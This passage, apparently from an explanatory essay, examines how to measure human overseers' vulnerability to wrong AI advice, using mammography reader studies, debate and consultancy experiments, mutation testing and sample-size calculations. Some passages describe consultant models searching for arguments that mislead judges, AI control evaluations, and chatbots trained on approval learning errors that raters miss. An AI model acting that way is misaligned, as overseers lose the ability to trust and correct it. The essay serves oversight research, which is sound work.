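Giving half the judges the story would combine the designs. Readers with unlimited time answer hard questions from this collection correctly about 89% of the time, so a wrong consultant would have plenty of room to lower judges' accuracy. Any drop would measure vulnerability in the same sense as in the X-ray study. Comparing it with the results of judges who haven't read the story would show how much having the evidence protects judges.

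### Average-case and worst-case tests

Suppose there are ten kinds of false argument, and an overseer always sees through nine of them but never the tenth. If researchers choose a kind at random, the overseer catches 90% of the errors, which is an average-case result. An adviser who has learned which kind works will use it every time, and the overseer will catch none of the errors in this worst case.

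A planted error tests one kind of mistake, whereas an adviser trying to persuade can search for a mistake that will fool the overseer. The clinical experiments used fixed wrong advice, with no such search, and McAleese's contractors searched a little when they wrote bugs to get past a critic. Khan and colleagues automated the search by having a consultant model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another model pick the one most likely to persuade. If each of 16 versions independently had a 10% chance of fooling a judge, and the selection were perfect, the chosen argument would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, chance of fooling the judge.

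Real selection is less reliable and the versions resemble each other, but the effect went in that direction. With a language model as judge, more searching made consultants arguing for wrong answers more persuasive relative to those arguing for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for right answers and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debate, the same kind of search raised accuracy because it helped the adviser with the right answer more.

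The human judges in that experiment saw arguments that a model had selected for their appeal to a model. Different arguments may be more persuasive to people, so the judges' 78% accuracy in consultancy isn't a worst-case result for humans.

Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst-case version of RLHF, but telling an adviser to defend a wrong answer doesn't make it good at doing so. Their judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 60% when a human consultant did. Testing only GPT-4 would have led someone to greatly overestimate how well these judges could resist a skilled persuader. A catch rate measured against one adversary is guaranteed only against adversaries who are no better at misleading the same overseers on the same task. GPT-4 is also a 2023 model, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Engels and colleagues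 in which every oversight method tested succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for debate, since their student debaters may not have found every dishonest strategy. In AI control evaluations, researchers instruct a model to play the attacker and check whether their safeguards hold. These evaluations are also worst-case tests and have the same limit.

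A hospital can't use a worst-case result to estimate how many patients its mammography software will harm, because the software's errors aren't chosen to mislead the radiologist. It needs an average over the errors the software actually makes. The case of a chatbot trained on human approval is less clear. The chatbot may have no aim of misleading anyone, but rewarding the mistakes that raters miss works, over many rounds, like a search for persuasive ones. Errors that researchers plant at random may therefore be easier to catch than the ones such a chatbot learns to make.

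## How far a measured failure rate carries over to ordinary use

Suppose a hospital learns that wrong advice from a piece of software costs its readers 30 percentage points of accuracy. Whether the hospital should use the software also depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much the right advice helps. Let g be the benefit of right advice in percentage points, h the vulnerability to wrong advice, and e the share of advice that is wrong. The average change in accuracy is then:

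net effect = (1 − e)g − eh

The aid breaks even when the two terms are equal, so that (1 − e)g = eh. Solving for e gives:

break-even share = g / (g + h)

With g = 5 and h = 30, the aid breaks even when 5/35 of its advice is wrong, or 14.3%.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.50 points | 9.00 points | −5.50 points |
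| 14.3% | 4.29 points | 4.29 points | 0 |
| 5% | 4.75 points | 1.50 points | +3.25 points |

This aid would do harm in an experiment where 30% of its advice is wrong, but it would help in a hospital where 5% is wrong. About 30% of the advice was wrong in the mammography experiments with invented categories, and 50% was wrong in the chatbot trials, so the overall accuracy figures from these studies can't show whether a product is worth using. The studies' estimates of g and h could show this if they carried over to ordinary work.

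When errors are rare, the benefit g matters more than the vulnerability h. At e = 5%, each extra point of h lowers the net effect by 0.05 points, while each extra point of g raises it by 0.95. If the true h were 60 instead of 30, the aid would still produce a net gain of 1.75 points, but if the true g were 1 instead of 5, it would produce a net loss of 0.55 points. Researchers who plant errors usually put most of their effort into measuring the harm, but for a fairly reliable product they would often learn more by measuring the benefit.

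The benefit can be very small. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, but correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having no explanation. This doesn't show that the benefit is zero, because a trial of this size could easily miss a gain of 2 points. With h = 30, that gain would put the break-even share of wrong explanations at 6.25%. If the benefit were zero, the break-even share would also be zero, and one wrong explanation in a thousand would make the aid harmful on average.

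### Do people notice how often an aid is wrong?

People may respond differently to a wrong suggestion when errors are rare than when they are common, so putting a new e into the formula while keeping the old h could give the wrong net gain. Someone who has seen hundreds of good suggestions has reason to check the next one less carefully, so h could be higher at a 5% error rate than at 30%. The benefit, g, would probably rise too. If the lower error rate raised h from 30 to 50 and g from 5 to 8, the net gain at 5% would be 5.1 points instead of 3.25.

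This adjustment requires people to notice how often the aid is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested something close to this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to recovery. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

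| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "high sensitivity" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
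| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians came to believe that the drug worked better for the patients the AI had picked. Those in the second also believed that a useless drug had a substantial effect. Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5 after all 60 patients.

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the AI's labels look better than they were. An average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would get better. Anyone who only counted recoveries would conclude that the labels were informative. To avoid this mistake, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only, and with so few patients that comparison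 is noisy.

This can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the physician did. An average physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. Those recoveries were good evidence against the drug, and most physicians evidently didn't use it.

Some deference was reasonable, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. The experiments also had no group that saw patients without labels, so they don't measure vulnerability. But they suggest that doctors can fail to notice a worthless classification even when they see every outcome at once. In ordinary work, outcomes arrive months later or never, so doctors would probably find it even harder to tell an aid that errs 5% of the time from one that errs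 30% of the time. Their trust may then depend more on the aid's reputation than on its error rate.

People can learn faster when they can recognise individual mistakes. The senior residents in the simulation with invented cancer risks trusted the AI much less when its estimate was wrong. Participants in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues couldn't identify an error from a single patient, because a patient with either label might or might not recover.

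### When the target is rare

Many reader studies also change the share of cases with disease. Half of the chest X-rays in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues came from patients with cancer, as did two-thirds of the Nottingham mammograms. In breast screening, the figure is below 1% (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Experts show a similar effect. When Evans and colleagues put a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinical reading procedure, trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time.

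One explanation, by Wolfe and Van Wert, is that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. Some misses are also slips, because a person who has pressed the "absent" key fifty times in a row may press it again by reflex. But the effect remains when researchers let people correct their slips.

Readers could be more or less vulnerable to wrong advice when cancers are rare. If readers working alone find 70% of cancers when they are rare but 93% when they are common, wrong advice has less accuracy to take away in the first case. But readers who already tend to stop searching early when cancers are rare may stop even sooner if the software marks nothing. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues that Kunar describes, people looked for a letter T among Ls, and wrong cues did more harm when the T was rare. If the same is true of radiologists,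 studies with many cancers underestimate how many more cancers wrong advice would make them miss in screening.

Rare targets also make average accuracy misleading. Take 10,000 mammograms, 100 of them with cancer, and an aid with g = 5 and h = 30 that is wrong on 5% of both kinds. Readers would give 325 more correct verdicts with the aid than alone, but only about three of those would be on cancers. Now suppose the aid misses 30% of the cancers and is still wrong on 5% of the healthy cases. Its overall error share rises only from 5% to 5.25%, and readers still give 316 more correct verdicts than they would alone, but they find five or six fewer cancers. A hospital should therefore work out the net effect separately for patients with and without the disease, using separate values of e, g and h for each group.

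#### A thousand mammograms per session

Testing low prevalence with radiologists is hard because they would have to read thousands of images. Kunar instead recruited people with no training in reading mammograms from a university participant pool, 20 for each of two experiments. She pasted pictures of four cancers onto normal mammograms and taught participants to recognise them. In each session, participants judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer.

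The "software" marked suspicious areas with a red box. It put the box around the cancer in 60 of the 100 cancer images, put it somewhere else in 20, and showed no box in the other 20. It also put a false box on 225 of the 900 healthy images. Cancers were therefore fairly rare, but the aid was wrong on 26.5% of all images.

Participants missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared with the mammogram. When they had to give their own answer before seeing the boxes, they missed 21%, with no significant difference in false alarms. But when the box was in the right place, they missed more cancers if they saw it after answering (11%) than if they saw it from the start (6%). Kunar suggests that people who have already said "no cancer" are inclined to stick to it.

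The gain came from images where the box was in the wrong place, and it may not mean that participants found more cancers. They reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so someone who believed a misplaced box and pressed "present" got credit for a cancer elsewhere in the breast that they had never seen. Participants missed fewer cancers overall with a misplaced box than with no box, which fits this explanation. Kunar recommends having participants click on the cancer in future experiments. Despite this problem, the experiment shows that a vulnerability measured with one way of displaying advice may not apply to another.

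In a third arrangement, participants gave their own answer and then chose whether to see the boxes, which they did for only 34% of the images. They missed more cancers than with automatic boxes (32% compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). If people consult an aid on a share u of cases and ignore it on the rest, the net effect becomes u[(1 − e)g − eh]. Optional use then reduces both the gain and the loss but doesn't change the break-even share. This holds only if people open right and wrong advice equally often and respond to it as they would to automatic advice.

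### What people know about the aid

Hospitals could try to lower h by warning doctors that the software makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested such warnings in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no training in mammography. In each experiment, half read about the benefits of the red boxes and half read about their drawbacks.

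| Experiment | Images with a mass or cancer | Message about costs | Misses when the box was in the wrong place | False alarms when a healthy image had a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | The boxes are likely to make you miss a cancer if used incorrectly | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2 | 50% | The boxes are often wrong, so ignore them | Fewer (p = 0.04) | Fewer (p = 0.03) |
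| 3 | 10% | Same as in experiment 2 | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.005) |

The mild warning in the first experiment had no measurable effect. The strong warning in the second reduced both kinds of error, and participants who read it missed no more cancers when the box was in the right place. But when cancers were rarer, in the third experiment, the warning had no detectable effect on misses. A hospital that relied on the second experiment might have expected a warning to reduce missed cancers in screening, where cancers are rarer still.

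The evidence for the reduction in misses was also weak. Kunar and Watson calculated a Bayes factor of 1.94, so their data were only about twice as likely if the warning worked as if it didn't. Neither experiment with the strong warning had a group with neutral instructions. Kunar and Watson told participants in the comparison group that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were, and asked them to use the boxes. This encouragement could have caused the difference by making people rely more on the boxes, while the warning did little.

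Participants told to ignore the boxes still made more errors when a box was wrong. Kunar and Watson think a bright red box draws the eye whether or not people want to look. However, participants in their second experiment averaged less than two seconds per image, while the Nottingham readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without any prompts. A box that holds someone's attention for half a second matters much more in a two-second search than in a 25-second one.

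*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested whether the red box was the whole problem by replacing it with a message beside the image. Its four experiments had a total of 152 untrained participants. Each person judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer, and the messages were correct about two-thirds of the time.

| Experiment | Participants | Message when the aid suspected cancer | Message otherwise |
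|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Across the four experiments, participants missed more cancers when the aid failed to flag them, and raised more false alarms when it flagged a healthy image. The aid's result affected misses more when it labelled every image than when it labelled only suspicious ones. Participants missed the fewest cancers overall in the first experiment, where the message was definite and appeared only on suspicious images. The message's wording and how often it appeared made no significant difference to false alarms.

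These results suggest caution about applying the chest X-ray study by Bernstein and colleagues to other products. Their software labelled every image "Normal" or "Abnormal", which resembles the third experiment. Software that shows no message about a missed cancer may mislead readers less than software that labels the X-ray normal. But Patterson and Kunar had no group without messages, so they compared one version of the aid with another. In the second experiment, participants missed more cancers when the aid displayed "Cancer Likely" than when it displayed no message, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. Each participant saw only ten cancers that the aid hadn't flagged, so chance could easily have affected the results.

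#### Telling people about their own mistakes

The unaided baseline also changes with what people believe. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) had 60 untrained people search 500 mammograms without any aid. Twenty of the mammograms showed a cancer. After each block of images, one group read invented feedback that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%.

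This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms. Its members did not get significantly better at telling cancers from healthy tissue; they became more willing to say "cancer". A third group, which read that it was doing better than average, performed like the group without feedback. In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues also gave people false feedback about their false alarms, hoping to reduce both kinds of error. Participants missed as many cancers as before and raised more false alarms.

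A researcher's instructions can shift the baseline before any AI appears. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists that a senior colleague would compare their performance, and programmers in the coding experiment with seeded defects learned halfway through that their work had faults. People doing ordinary work get neither message. If a study's instructions make people more suspicious in both the aided and unaided sessions, some of the effect cancels out when researchers subtract one result from the other, but the effect of feedback given only partway through does not.

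### Do artificial errors predict real ones?

Even with a realistic error rate and realistic instructions, the injected errors may differ from those a working AI makes. Software engineers have faced the same problem for decades. To evaluate a set of automatic tests, they make many copies of a program, each with one small artificial fault, such as a "less than" sign turned into "less than or equal to". They call these copies mutants and count how many the tests catch. The count is useful only if tests that catch more mutants also catch more real faults.

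In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues compared how well tests detected real faults and mutants, which are versions of a program with small artificial changes. They used 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Detection of the two was correlated, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also caught additional mutants. Mutants could not substitute for 17% of the real faults, including some where the developer had chosen the wrong algorithm, which no small change to a line could imitate.

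Papadakis, Shin and colleagues were less optimistic in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). Larger test sets catch more mutants and more real faults, and when the researchers controlled for size, the correlation between the two became weak. Choosing the tests with the highest mutant scores still improved the detection of real faults. Mutants may therefore help people write better tests, even though the share of mutants caught is a poor estimate of the share of real faults caught.

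The equivalent check for injected AI errors would start with natural errors that researchers had found without relying on an overseer to notice them, for instance through biopsies or exhaustive software tests. Some overseers would judge a mix of these and injected errors, while others would judge the same cases without advice. Researchers would repeat this under several conditions, such as different displays or training courses, and compare the vulnerabilities.

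| Way of displaying the advice | Vulnerability to injected errors | Natural errors, outcome 1 | Natural errors, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 40 points | 55 points | 30 points |
| Advice with a confidence score | 30 points | 45 points | 45 points |
| Own answer first, then advice | 20 points | 35 points | 40 points |

In the first outcome, the harm measured with injected errors is 15 points too low each time, but the displays are still ranked correctly. A hospital could use these results to choose a display, but not to predict how many patients the software will harm. In the second outcome, the results would lead the hospital to replace the best display with a worse one.

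The confidence light in the chatbot trial by Qazi and colleagues may catch planted errors better than ChatGPT's own. Mahmud's comparison of natural and inserted bugs in chip designs comes closest to checking for such a difference, but its reviewers were models judging code directly, so it can't show how wrong advice affects people.

The lesson from the second software study also applies here. An overseer who spends longer on every item, or rejects more items, will catch more injected errors and more natural ones. Researchers would have to allow for time and false positives before concluding that skill at catching one kind of error carries over to the other.

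The check is also harder with people than with software tests, because a person who keeps finding errors may start looking for them, whereas a test gives the same result however many faults the program contains. Natural and injected errors must therefore appear at the same rate, or the comparison will confuse the kind of error with its frequency. It would be best, but also most expensive, to run the whole check at close to the real product's error rate.

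### How many injected errors a study needs

Clinicians have little time, so researchers keep their studies short. The physicians in *Do as AI say* judged only eight cases, a number kept low so that enough physicians would finish. Recruiting more people compensates poorly for a short list of cases when errors differ a lot in how easy they are to catch. In the coding experiment, for example, the share of people who resolved a defect ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the defect.

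Suppose overseers catch 40% of injected errors on average. The true catch rate varies between errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is roughly what the coding experiment suggests after allowing for chance. Overseers differ in skill with a standard deviation of 15 points. If every one of n overseers judges all k errors, the standard error of the measured catch rate, in percentage points, is:

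√(400/k + 225/n + 1,775/(kn))

The first term is the random variation from which errors the researchers picked, the second is the variation from which people they recruited, and the third is the variation that remains in individual verdicts.

| Injected errors (k) | Overseers (n) | Verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 12.9 points |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 10.3 points |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 8.4 points |
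| 40 | 10 | 400 | 6.1 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 3.6 points |

With only four errors, going from 10 to 100 overseers hardly improves the precision of the measured failure rate. Keeping 10 overseers and tripling the number of errors helps more and takes less than a third as many verdicts. Even with an unlimited supply of overseers, four errors would leave a standard error of 10 points, so a 95% interval would stretch about 20 points in each direction. Narrowing that to 10 points takes at least 16 errors, and narrowing it to 5 takes at least 64. The chest X-ray study had four cancers with a false "Normal", and the chatbot trials altered three cases each.

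A paper's confidence intervals may not reveal this problem. If the statistics treat the cases as fixed, the interval describes only how other readers would do on the same four cancers.

Researchers can use more errors without taking more of the overseers' time. They could prepare 60 errors and give each of ten overseers a different 12, so that two people judge each error. The standard error would fall from 8.4 points to 6.6 with the same 120 verdicts. But the researchers would have to prepare 60 believable errors with a reliable ground truth.

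The same logic applies to vulnerability, but here the relevant variation is in how much each wrong suggestion lowers accuracy. If a false "Normal" lowers accuracy by about 30 points on every cancer, a few cancers are enough to measure the effect, even if some are much easier to find than others. If it lowers accuracy by 60 points on a faint tumour and not at all on an obvious one, the estimate depends heavily on which tumours the researchers chose. For the same reason, a comparison of two displays on the same cases needs fewer errors if the better display helps by a similar amount on each case.

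### Artificial tasks and ground truth

Some researchers object to the whole approach. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, write that empirical research on oversight consists largely of controlled studies of "mostly artificial verification tasks using proxy measures". To learn how people oversee AI in their actual jobs, they interviewed 17 developers who regularly work with coding agents.

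The developers oversaw the agent by setting limits before giving it a task, working out a plan with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. An experiment with seeded defects in finished code tests only the review. A developer who is poor at spotting bugs would score poorly as an overseer in that experiment, but may still get good work from an agent by giving it small tasks and correcting its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

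The criticism fairly describes what these experiments leave out. But interviews are worse than experiments at revealing mistakes that nobody noticed. A developer who trusts passing tests can explain this habit in detail without knowing how many bugs it has let through. The sample was also narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

Mammography researchers had already argued for artificial tasks. Patterson and Kunar point out that misses are easy to measure in a laboratory but hard to measure in a clinic, and Kunar makes the same point about clinical trials. She adds that laboratory studies let researchers vary the advice without interfering with anyone's care.

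This is a good reason to use cases with known answers, but they can also be used outside a laboratory. Evans and colleagues put cases of known cancer into a clinical reading procedure. A hospital could go further and attach a false "Normal" to an archived mammogram in a radiologist's ordinary worklist. As in the laboratory studies, missing a cancer in an archived case could not hurt the patient, although the extra cases would take time from current patients. At one planted case in 200, a radiologist would see 16 in 3,200 mammograms. The hospital would need the radiologists to agree to occasional tests. Radiologists who know about the tests may read more carefully, though it is hard to stay alert for something that happens once in 200 cases.

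Researchers could also plant errors at the earlier stages of oversight that the developers described. For example, an agent's ten-step plan for moving a customer database might delete the old copy before checking the new one. The developer could catch this when reading the plan, watching the agent work, or reviewing the finished script. Planting the same mistake at each point, with different developers, would show where people are most likely to catch it.
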